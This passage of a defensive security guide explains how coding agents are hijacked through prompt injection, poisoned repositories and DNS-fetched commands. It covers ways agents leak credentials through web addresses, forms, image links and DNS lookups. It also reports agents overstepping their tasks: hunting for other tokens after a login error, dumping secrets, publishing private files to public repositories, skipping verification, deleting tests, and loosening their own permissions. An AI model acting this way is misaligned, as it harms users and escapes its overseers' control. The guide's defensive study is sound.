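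The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

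Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. A person can make the same mistake by pasting one agent's summary of a web page into a request to another agent.

### What the separation costs

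*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that a program adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. DRIFT, which restricts tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, cut that share from 70.2 to 45.6 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5.

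Progent is a compromise that reduces task completion less. It limits which tools the agent can call for each request, and it lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.4 to 7.7 percent. These results come mostly from small or older models, and stronger ones may lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own design tended to reduce task completion less as models improved.

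Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because a planning model can't plan for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list. Such requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with at most 63.9 percent for more specific requests. Users can therefore reduce the risk with almost no effort by naming the action and the recipient in their request.

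### How limits erode

Users gradually remove limits that get in the way of their work. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent writes. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

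Anthropic reports that a quarter of its users' interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 percent of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, but they are specific and come from its users' settings, so they are worth taking seriously. They do not show how many of these users were working inside a virtual machine or container, where bypassing the checks is less dangerous.

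When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that usually applies to every later session in the same repository. If the user does this for a test command, it may still run without asking them months later, after strangers have contributed new tests.

Bypassing permission checks can also weaken an active sandbox. With checks bypassed, Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking, and sandboxed commands can reach sites not on the permitted list. Users can prevent both by turning off these retries and strictly enforcing the list.

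Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, ignores the broadest allow rules. It doesn't delete them, so they take effect again if the user switches to another mode. The `/permissions` command lists every saved rule and the file it came from. A user can replace a rule for all Python commands with one for the exact command they need, and keep the sandbox on in case that command does more than the user expects.

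An organisation can prevent some of this erosion by taking the choice away from individual users. OpenAI's administrators require staff to run Codex in a sandbox, and staff can't override the setting. Claude Code has similar controls, but administrators have to lock the list of allowed sites separately, or developers can add to it. Administrators also have to respond quickly when someone needs a new site, or staff will have a reason to work outside the managed system.

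## Warning signs: credential access and unexpected network requests

An unexpected action is a tool call that the user's request does not explain. Agents often read credentials and contact unfamiliar sites during legitimate work, so neither is proof of an attack. The combination is much more suspicious, because theft usually requires the agent to read a secret and then send it somewhere.

An agent can read credentials and send them out within seconds. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, describes a test by the security company Adversa AI on Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The researchers ran the agent in a mode that carries out steps without asking for approval, and had it read a web page containing scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded and followed them, and 28 seconds later the contents of a file of production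 passwords arrived on the researchers' server. Nothing on the screen showed the user that a file had left the machine.

One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. A user who lets Copilot pick the model automatically doesn't see which one it picked. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

The agent's answer may not mention a theft, but reviewers can look for it in the log of the agent's tool calls. The agent may read a secret and send it out many steps later, because the secret stays in its context. Both steps may also appear in one log entry, since a single shell command can read a file and send it out without the secret entering the context.

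### Where credentials sit on a computer

An agent on a user's own computer normally runs with the user's access, so it can open every file the user can unless a sandbox or separate account prevents it. Most credentials are stored in a few standard places.

| Place | What it holds | What access looks like in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Settings that programs receive when they start, often including passwords | `env` or `printenv`, which print all of them, or a script that reads them |
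| `.env` files | A project's settings, including its passwords | A file read or text search that covers `.env` or `.env.prod` |
| Key folders such as `.ssh` | Private keys for logging in to servers | A command that lists, copies or prints files in the folder |
| Cloud settings such as `.aws` | Access keys for rented servers and storage | A read of the credentials file, or a cloud command that uses the saved login |
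| Browser profiles | Saved passwords and session cookies | A command that copies the profile or opens its cookie database |
| Agent settings and instruction files | Approved commands, and keys that somebody pasted in | An ordinary read at the start of a session, so check the file itself for keys |

Developers use `.env` files to give a program its passwords when it runs on a laptop. Ideally these would be test passwords that open nothing important, but eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) points out that smaller services often have no test version, so live passwords end up in the file. Experienced developers tell git, the program that records a project's history, to leave `.env` out of the repository. This keeps the file off GitHub but doesn't stop an agent on the same computer from reading it.

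Environment variables can spread further than an agent's log shows. *Unleashing Chaos*, a research paper from the security company Trend Micro, says that many programs load them into memory without needing them. If such a program crashes, any passwords in those variables may end up in the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that developers use to find the fault. The agent's log would contain only the program's name.

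Browser profiles are valuable because they hold session cookies. A website gives the browser a session cookie after the user logs in, and anyone who copies it can often act as that user without a password or a second login step. In a test described on longform.social, testers asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to search the social network X. The computer was logged in to X, but the agent's separate browser profile was not. When the testers told the agent to copy the cookies from the logged-in session into its own browser, it tried. For browsing tasks that don't need a login, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends the logged-out mode of its Atlas browser.

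People also paste keys into the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* found working credentials in such files in public repositories, including database logins and keys for payment services. In two thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in the project's other documentation. A developer who checks only the README for secrets would miss most of these leaks.

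### When access is legitimate

Agents need credentials for much useful work, such as pushing code to GitHub or updating a website. Access is generally legitimate when the user's task needs that particular credential and the program sends it only to the service it belongs to. For example, if a user asks an agent to push a branch, git will look up the saved GitHub login and send it to GitHub. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "standard credential flows" among the actions that auto mode allows even when they technically match one of its blocking rules.

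An agent can often use a credential without seeing it. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) describes letting agents use server keys, login tokens and an email password. The secrets are kept in a password vault, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values. This also makes the log easier to read, because if the agent never needs to see a password, any command that prints one is unexpected.

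Some cases are harder to judge. In *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, Smith (2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details about the company's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and looked them up using the engineer's existing command-line login. The lookup served the task, and the engineer might well have agreed to it. But nobody had offered the agent the login, which may also have allowed it to change or delete those systems. The account comes from a promotion for HYPR, which sells a product for managing agents' access, but the same situation could easily arise for anyone who stays signed in to a cloud service.

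Software may not interrupt an agent every time it opens a sensitive file. According to Anthropic's description of auto mode, file reads and text searches with the agent's built-in tools are on a fixed list of actions that run without review because they can't change anything. Shell commands and web requests do go to a reviewing model. That model might therefore detect a theft only when the agent tries to send the data.

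### A login error, then a search for other tokens

Anthropic gives an example of suspicious credential access, adapted from its internal log of incidents. An agent hit a login error partway through a task. It began searching systematically through environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking the user for help. Auto mode is meant to block this search because the agent could find tokens that belong to a different task.

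A login error may mean that a limit on the agent's access is working as intended. Suppose an agent has a token that can read a project but can't publish a new release, and it gets an error when it tries to publish. A token from another folder might let it continue, but might also let it delete the project, and the service would record the agent's actions under the name of the token's owner. Only the user can decide whether the agent should have wider access.

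In a log, this looks like a failed login followed by searches for words such as "token", "secret" or "key" in places unrelated to the task. A narrower check is usually fine. For example, if the program's documentation names one variable that must contain the login, the agent can reasonably check whether that variable exists without printing its value.

Anthropic classes the example as overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. A hijacked agent can produce very similar tool calls. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that checked whether a computer had an AI agent installed, then prompted the agent to search the whole file system for files likely to contain secrets. Its targets included `.env` files, GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys.

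A user who sees such a search can stop it without knowing which explanation is right, and work out the cause afterwards. Auto mode blocks the action in either case.

### The missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 that began with a similar obstacle and involved no attacker. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It then read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live credentials, including production passwords and tokens for human resources systems. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files, over ten sessions.

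When an agent prints a password, the password goes to the model's server as part of the agent's context. The harness may also save it in a transcript on disk, and the agent may repeat it in a summary or a review comment. Anyone who can read one of those copies can use the password.

The task gave the assistant a reason to look for a configuration file, but not to read every variable on the machine. It could have asked the user where the file was, or listed the variables' names without their values. It's worth stopping an agent from dumping every setting when it needs only one, even if it has an innocent reason.

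Udinmwen also notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which helps explain why this could continue for ten sessions. An agent usually starts a new session without the previous conversation, so a correction made in one session may have no effect in the next. Removing the passwords from the agent's environment would have protected them in every session.

### How data can leave

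The simplest way to send data out is to put it in a web address. The part of an address after a question mark often contains search terms, but an agent can also put a password there. The site's owner receives the full address with the request, so the agent only has to open the page, and the page can be blank. Attackers often have the agent encode the data first, as in issue 28575 with the Gemini CLI token, which produces a long run of apparently random letters and digits. Many legitimate download links also contain such strings, so a long address is more suspicious when it comes soon after a credential read.

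Agents can also submit data through a form. In Okta's *Phishing the agent*, researchers built a website for an imaginary pie business, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details. When told to fill it in, an agent put its whole store of credentials into the email field, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens. The agent was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do this. The warning sign to look for is a field that contains far more than the form asked for.

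Code usually leaves a machine through a push, which copies files and their history to a repository. If the repository is public, anyone can read them. Paste and code-sharing sites publish a single piece of text at its own web address, and developers often use them to share logs or scripts. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to share a script for debugging through Gist, GitHub's code-sharing service. Auto mode blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential.

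An image link can leak data without any tool call. If the agent's reply contains a link to an image on the web, the program that displays the reply may fetch the image automatically. An attacker can get the agent to write private data into the image's address, so that fetching the image sends the data out. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the agent's log may show no network request.

A domain name lookup can carry data too. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). Whoever owns a domain can run the server that handles lookups for names within it. If an agent looks up a name that begins with an encoded password, that server receives the password. This can work even when a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. The warning sign is a lookup of a long, random-looking name, especially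 one that no later step uses.

### What to ask about a destination

Three questions will sort most network requests. Did the task name this destination? What is the agent sending? Who can read it there?

In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload an internal report to an internal drive, and the upload failed. It then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone on the web could have read it. The task had named the internal drive but not the public site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A reviewer who checked only whether the action served the user's goal might have approved it, because Claude was still trying to deliver the report.

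Many harmless requests go to sites the user didn't name. Installing one program can involve downloads from several sites, and a user can't be expected to list them all. For these requests, what the agent sends matters more than the destination. Fetching a public manual normally reveals little more than which page the agent wants. But Anthropic says auto mode should refuse to send environment variables to an outside address, whatever prompted the agent to try, so the reviewing model doesn't need to have seen the web page or file that prompted it.

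An agent can also send data to the wrong place inside the company. Anthropic's incident log includes another case, where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The token stayed within the company, but an engineer's personal login shouldn't be put where other users of the cluster might be able to read it.

Agents can recognise that information is sensitive and still fail to consider who will read it. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) jointly tested how agents handle data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They checked separately for two risks, a lack of data awareness, such as failing to keep a password secret, and a lack of audience awareness, such as failing to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. A salary list may be suitable for the finance department but no one else, so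 scanning the file alone cannot determine whether the agent should send it.

Such mistakes also happen outside tests. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of real failures compiled by Cyera, a company that sells data security, lists 22 incidents in which sensitive data or secrets ended up outside their intended boundary. They include customer records exposed publicly and internal information posted to the wrong audience. The collection also lists 137 incidents of other real-world damage, such as broken systems and lost money, so leaks are far from the most common way agents cause harm, at least among the cases Cyera found.

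### OpenAI's Safe Url check

A list of permitted sites controls where an agent can connect. OpenAI's Safe Url check examines the data in a request. It is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it obtained during the conversation.

Suppose ChatGPT has read an email containing an employee's name and home address. A hostile message then gets it to open a web address containing those details, much as the office email from 2025 did. The details came from the conversation, so the check should flag the request. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way to do the task.

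Safe Url applies when an agent opens pages or bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and when Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, searches the web or opens a page. Searches need checking because the search terms go to another company. Small applications that ChatGPT creates or uses run in a sandbox, which can detect unexpected communications and prompt the user for consent.

The check compares outgoing data with information from the conversation, so it probably would not catch a script that reads a password file and sends it directly, because the password never enters the conversation. OpenAI's description covers browsing, searching and ChatGPT's applications, but does not mention shell commands. Someone running a coding agent therefore needs separate limits on what its commands can read and where they can connect.

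OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so users should rarely see a Safe Url question. The question shows the information that the other site would receive. A user who asked for a hotel comparison and sees their passport number in the request should refuse it, even if the hotel's website is genuine.

### A permitted domain can be the wrong destination

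A permitted site such as github.com can hold both private and public repositories, and an agent can easily confuse the two. In *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Coding agents had put the images there while their users were trying to share them with colleagues.

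Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes developers who made a routine request for a code change with before-and-after screenshots. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but could not attach a picture. A person would get round this by dragging the picture into a browser window, which an agent working in a terminal can't do. So the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests. The developers saw the pictures in the right place and carried on.

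Some of the images showed customers' billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features. In 93 percent of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed it. Ordinary secret scanners would also have missed the images, because they search only text.

A network list could not have prevented this without cutting the agents off from GitHub. The warning sign was a command that created a public repository during a task that required only a pull request. Anthropic's auto mode has a more specific check. Before a push or pull request goes ahead, the reviewing model is given the destination's status (public, private or trusted), so it can allow a push to the team's private repository and block the same push to a public one.

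A leak sent by email can also look normal in a network log. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a lab test by the security company Varonis. After receiving a convincing email, an OpenClaw agent forwarded fake cloud keys, database logins and server access details to an outside Gmail address. An agent that handles mail needs access to the mail service, so the log would show a connection to a permitted site, and a reviewer would need to check the recipient's address to spot the leak.

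Park warns in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that attackers can also send data through well-known sites, or through respectable sites they have broken into, because standard blocklists don't include these. A user who recognizes a site's name in the log knows who runs the site, but can't tell from the name who controls the page or account that receives the data.

### Leaks without a request by the agent

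An agent can also leave a secret in a file that a person later publishes. Claude Code keeps its "don't ask again" rules in a settings file inside the project folder, often with the approved command word for word. If the command contained a password, the file does too, and the developer may then push the password to GitHub with the rest of the folder.

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that such leaks had exposed 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Some were in the settings file itself. Others, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), were in older versions that git had kept, in settings shared by a team, or in transcripts of agent conversations that people had stored in their repositories.

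Most published copies of the file are harmless. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports more than 104,000 copies, of which 1,122, about 1 percent, contained real secrets. It also reports a larger count by the company GitGuardian, which found 31,088 different secrets in 23,276 repositories. Of these secrets, 5,343 still worked when GitGuardian found them. In 263 repositories, an AI agent or its automated workflow, rather than a person, had committed the secrets.

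Of 16 coding agents that Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved complete approved commands in a project file by default. Anthropic's documentation advises users to keep the file out of version control, but Claude Code doesn't exclude it automatically in each repository. In a first-person account published by ironPeak, a security professional describes approving commands after a half-second glance and later finding database passwords and API keys in the project's git history.

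It is harder to say how much agents add to leaked secrets in general. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 percent of public commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits, but cautions against treating the gap as a failure of the tool. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how experienced the developers are or how often their projects need an API key.

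Before the agent saves the command, a permission prompt may show that it contains a password, which is a reason to approve the command only once or to have the agent get the password from a vault. Later, the agent's settings file may appear among the changes about to be committed, which is a reason to leave the file out. A network list and a check on outgoing web addresses are both unlikely to catch this kind of leak when the agent saves the command. If the file is already public, the user has to replace the password, because deleting the file leaves the old version in git's history.

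### Harmless, doubtful and stop-now examples

The same tool call can belong in a different group if the user asked for it. If the user is unsure about an action, they should pause the agent and check before letting it continue.

| What the log shows | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes to the private branch the user named, using the saved GitHub login | Harmless | The task needs the login, and git sends it only to GitHub |
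| The project's tests load a `.env` file that contains only test passwords | Harmless | The program needs its settings, and these passwords open nothing important |
| The agent downloads a package that the project already lists, from the usual source | Harmless | The task explains the request, and the agent sends no private data |
| The agent prints a whole `.env` file to find one setting | Doubtful | It may need the setting, but every password in the file is now in its context |
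| The agent uses the cloud login that the user is already signed in with | Doubtful | The lookup may help with the task, but the user never offered the login |
| An installer contacts a site the user doesn't recognise | Doubtful | Installers often use several sites, so check who runs this one and what it receives |
| A web search includes a customer's name or an unreleased product | Doubtful | The search company receives the words, and the task may not need them |
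| After a login error, the agent searches other folders for tokens | Stop now | Nobody gave it those tokens, and they may allow much more than the task requires |
| The agent opens the browser's cookie database while editing documentation | Stop now | The task needs no login, and the cookies would let the agent act as the user |
| The agent creates a public repository or paste for internal files | Stop now | Anyone can read them, even if the agent meant to share them with one colleague |
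| A form field or email to an outsider contains passwords or keys | Stop now | The recipient could use them immediately |
| Soon after reading a key, the agent opens an address or looks up a name containing a long encoded string | Stop now | The string may be the key, and the request itself delivers it |

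## Warning signs: commands and changes the task does not explain

Much of what an agent runs will be new to its user, so an unfamiliar command is not necessarily unexpected. Someone who asks for a program that resizes photographs may never have seen the command that installs an image library, but the request explains it. The request does not explain why the agent would add a login key to the computer, even if the user knows what a login key is.

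An action can be related to a user's request without being authorised. Anthropic gives two examples from its log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

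In Claude Code's auto mode, a user must name both a blocked action and the detail that makes it dangerous in order to allow it. "You can force-push" is not enough, according to Anthropic, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. A person reading a log can apply the same standard by looking for the words in the request that call for the action. If the only explanation comes from a file or an error message the agent read, it's worth finding out what the action does before letting it run.

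### Downloading and running code in one step

A single command can fetch a script from a web address and pass it to the shell. In a log, this often appears as `curl`, an address, a vertical bar and `bash`. The script runs immediately, so nobody gets a chance to read it first, and there may be no copy to examine afterwards. This is the official installation method for many reputable programs, so an agent that needs one of them may well use it.

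The user should check that the task needs the program and that the address belongs to its maker. It is safer to have the agent save the script to a file, read the file, and run it as a separate step. Auto mode blocks downloading and executing code by default.

Real attackers use this technique against developers. Microsoft (2026) describes repositories containing a settings file for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer opened and trusted the folder, the editor started a task that fetched a program from a hosting service and ran it. Because the editor launches such a task itself, the task may not appear in an agent's log.

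### Encoded or unreadable commands

An encoded command usually looks like a long string of random letters, followed by an instruction to decode it and run the result. The encoding hides the command from anyone skimming the log and from rules that search for particular words. Programmers also encode data for ordinary reasons, such as to keep a shell from misreading an image or a passage full of quotation marks.

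The destination of the decoded text matters most. Saving a decoded image to a file is routine, but decoded text sent to a shell runs as a command, and ordinary commands rarely need encoding. A user can paste the string into a separate decoding tool to read it without running it.

In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a shell command it can't fully analyse. Anthropic notes that an allow rule covering part of the command does not prevent this prompt, although sandboxed commands can run without it. In auto mode, the reviewing model is instructed to judge a command by what it does rather than how it is worded. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the model is supposed to evaluate the script.

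### Undeclared packages

Most software projects list the packages they use in a manifest, and many also record the exact versions in a lock file. Auto mode allows an agent to install the packages listed in these files. Any other package brings in code from an author the project's developers have not chosen, and some packages run a script as soon as they are installed.

A new feature may need a new package, and the agent should normally add it to the manifest, where other developers will see it. The user should also check the spelling of the name, who publishes the package and where the agent downloads it from. The download source is easy to miss, and almost all the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests overlooked a changed one. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from switching a project to an outside package source that doesn't fit the task. It also blocks an agent from bypassing a company's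 internal source if the user or an administrator has told Claude Code that one exists.

### Login keys, scheduled jobs and startup files

Some changes keep working after the agent's session ends. Security engineers call this persistence. A computer that accepts remote logins keeps a list of public keys for each account. If an agent adds a key to that list, whoever holds the matching private key can log in without a password. A scheduled job, often called a cron job, runs a command at set times. A startup file such as `.zshrc` runs its commands whenever the user opens a terminal. An attacker who has access for only a few seconds can use any of these to return later.

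The same changes are normal when the user has asked for a nightly backup or wants to give a colleague access to a server. Installers often add a line to a startup file so the terminal can find the new program. The user should find out who holds the matching private key for any added key, and should read the command in any new scheduled job or startup line, along with any script it calls.

Claude Code gives extra protection to startup files, editor settings and the folder where git keeps its records. A saved allow rule can't approve changes to these in advance. The mode that bypasses permission checks removes this protection, so a user who has worked in that mode should check these files afterwards.

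### Disabled logs and skipped checks

An agent may switch off a log because it is filling the disk or because its output makes an error hard to find. But without the log, a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what happened next. The user should check which events the log recorded and whether the agent turned it back on. A log of security events or of the agent's own actions should normally stay on. Auto mode lets Claude read its session transcripts but blocks it from writing to them, because writing to them would let it alter the record a reviewer relies on.

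Many programs also have an option that skips a safety check. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. Skipping a check can be reasonable on a private test server, where a certificate warning may not matter much. The user should still find out what the check was for and why it failed, because it may have found a real problem.

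An agent can also get past a check by changing it. If a user asks for all the tests to pass, the agent could delete the ones that fail. Auto mode blocks Claude from removing tests that protect security features such as logins, or forcing those tests to pass. It also blocks Claude from disabling a project's automated checks or merging a pull request that no person has approved. A reviewer can look for these changes by reading deleted lines as carefully as new ones.

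### Changes to the agent's own permissions

An agent that can edit its own settings might add an allow rule, turn off its sandbox or connect a new tool. It can also start a second agent with permission prompts switched off, as the file in the Downloads folder instructed Codex to do. These changes matter even if nothing harmful follows immediately, because a later harmful command may run without a prompt.

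Users sometimes ask an agent to change its settings, for example to stop it from asking about the same test command every few minutes. The user should then read the exact rule being added. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that rules for every command beginning with `python` or `curl` "often erase the very boundary" that review is meant to protect. Yet OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had written such a rule for `python`.

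Both companies' automatic reviewers are meant to block such changes. OpenAI lists "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions that Auto-review should stop. Anthropic also covers a less obvious method, in which Claude sends keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its controls as if it were the user.

### Mozilla's demonstration of a hidden download

In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, showed that an attack can involve several of these actions without any of them appearing in the agent's tool calls. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built an ordinary-looking repository for a deployment tool and gave it to Claude Code. The attack went as follows:

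1. A developer asked the agent to get the newly downloaded project running.
2. The agent read the setup notes, installed the listed packages and tried to use the program.
3. The program stopped with an error message, which said that it needed initialising and gave the command for doing so.
4. The agent ran that command, which was also in the setup notes.
5. The command started a script that looked up a DNS text record, a piece of text that the owner of an internet domain can publish. The script then ran that text as a command.
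6. The command connected the developer's computer to the attacker's server, giving the attacker a shell with all the developer's access.

The developer saw only two lines on the screen, a notice that the platform was initialising and another that the environment was ready. The attacker could now read any passwords and keys in the environment variables and add a login key or scheduled job before disconnecting.

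The harmful command was in the DNS record, so nobody could have found it by searching the repository. SecurityWeek notes that the attacker can also change the command at any time. Such a change does not appear in the project's history.

The repository was not entirely free of malicious code, because its setup script contained a line that fetched text from the internet and ran it. Hall and Engelbrecht say that no human reviewer would ever see the harmful command, but someone who read the script could have seen that it would run whatever the record contained. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand without reading the script would have triggered the same attack.

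Someone watching only the agent's tool calls would have seen much less evidence of the attack. The user had asked for a working project, which explains both installing the packages and running the initialisation command. The download was inside a script that the command called. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a successful demonstration but do not say how often the attack worked or which model the agent used, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how likely it is.

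They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches. Users can do part of this themselves by reading the scripts in an unfamiliar repository before setup to check whether any of them runs something it has just downloaded. A sandbox that blocks unapproved network addresses would probably also have stopped the attacker's connection, even after the script had started.

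### When the user has asked for the harmful command

The signal is weaker still when running the attacker's code is part of the task. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with a benchmark called CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"). They took 20 real open-source repositories and added code that read a system file and sent its contents to a test server. They put the harmful command either directly in a file the task would use or in a script hidden deeper in the repository that that file called.

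They then ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on four kinds of task, varying the wording of the request and the agent's extra instructions, for a total of 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful when the data reached the server, and used another model to judge whether the agent had flagged the danger.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent flagged the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
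| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Attacks worked most often when the user had asked the agent to run the tests. The poisoned code was in a test file, so the agent triggered it by doing what the user asked. A user reading the log would have seen a test command after asking for tests.

Zhu and colleagues think the rates were low for bug fixes and new features because the agent was less likely to run the poisoned file while making a selective change to the code. The agent almost never flagged the danger in those tasks, so the low rates do not mean that it was more alert.

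One of the repositories was axios, a widely used JavaScript library. When asked to set up the project, the agent read the package settings, noticed a suspicious script that would run before installation, and warned the user in time. When asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned test file, treated it as a normal part of the test system, and kept fixing and rerunning the tests. The comparison isn't perfect because the harmful code was in a different file for each task, but the agent read the poisoned file in both cases.

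The same pattern appeared across the repositories. When the agent had no extra instructions and had read the poisoned file, attacks succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs where it was running tests and 26.4 percent of runs where it was setting up the project. So having an agent read a file first is not a reliable safeguard.

### Warnings that came too late

Zhu and colleagues also tried telling the agent to be careful. Some runs included ordinary skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. Others added security rules to those skills, such as a ban on running unverified code. With the rules, the share of runs with a warning rose from 10.1 to 14.8 percent. The attack success rate fell from 25.5 to 22.3 percent, but that difference could be due to chance, and the rate was 22.6 percent with no skills or rules.

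The warning often came while the harmful code was running or after it finished. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend stopping the agent automatically when a warning appears, and checking configuration and test files more strictly before anything runs them. A user who finds a warning at the end of a completed task should assume the code may already have run.

The wording of the request made a smaller difference. Attacks succeeded in 20.5 percent of runs with very short, vague requests, compared with 25.8 percent with the standard wording. In one project, the agent made 37 tool calls with the short request instead of 52, and stopped before reaching the poisoned tests. Short requests are a poor way to stay safe, because the agent also completed fewer tasks with them.

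### How other agents compared

The researchers repeated the test with other agents and models, without skills or security rules. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Agent and model | Running tests | Setup | New features | Bug fixes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 29.6% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 22.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 23.0% |
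| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 6.6% |

Running tests was the most dangerous task for all four. GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so the software around a model can greatly affect how vulnerable it is.

The low rates for OpenCode and Claude Code may partly be due to unfinished tasks, since an agent that gives up before running the tests can't trigger code hidden in them. One of the paper's tables gives a task completion rate of 36.8 percent for Codex with GPT-5.4, 20.6 percent for OpenCode and zero for Claude Code. These figures are doubtful, because another table gives 64.3 percent for the same Codex setup. The results are therefore weak evidence that Claude Code is safer.

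All the agents could take any action without approval, so the benchmark does not show how well permission prompts or automatic reviewers would have worked. A prompt asking to run the tests might not have helped much, since most users who had just asked for the tests would approve it. Running an unfamiliar repository's tests is safer in a sandbox with no credentials or network access.

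## Who should review the agent's actions: people, software or both

Warning signs help only if a person or a program catches them before the action runs. Coding agents at first left this to the user, who answered a permission prompt for each risky action. Claude Code now has a second model review actions by default, and Codex offers a similar reviewer. The main argument for the change is that people review actions poorly when they have to answer many prompts.

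### What 1,053 testers approved

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

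Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and its block rate did not vary with the length of the session.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring testers to routinely approve every command as well would have stopped 943 in total, just six more than the classifier alone.

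Keeping the purpose from the testers was sensible. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people deceived through compromised agents, also observes participants doing realistic tasks without telling them it is a security test. But Anthropic's testers had no data or code of their own at stake. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to refuse a dangerous command, and they know better which commands belong in those projects. They also answer prompts for months instead of one session, which could make them less attentive. Anthropic's study can't show which effect is larger, so 13.6 percent is not an estimate for developers in general.

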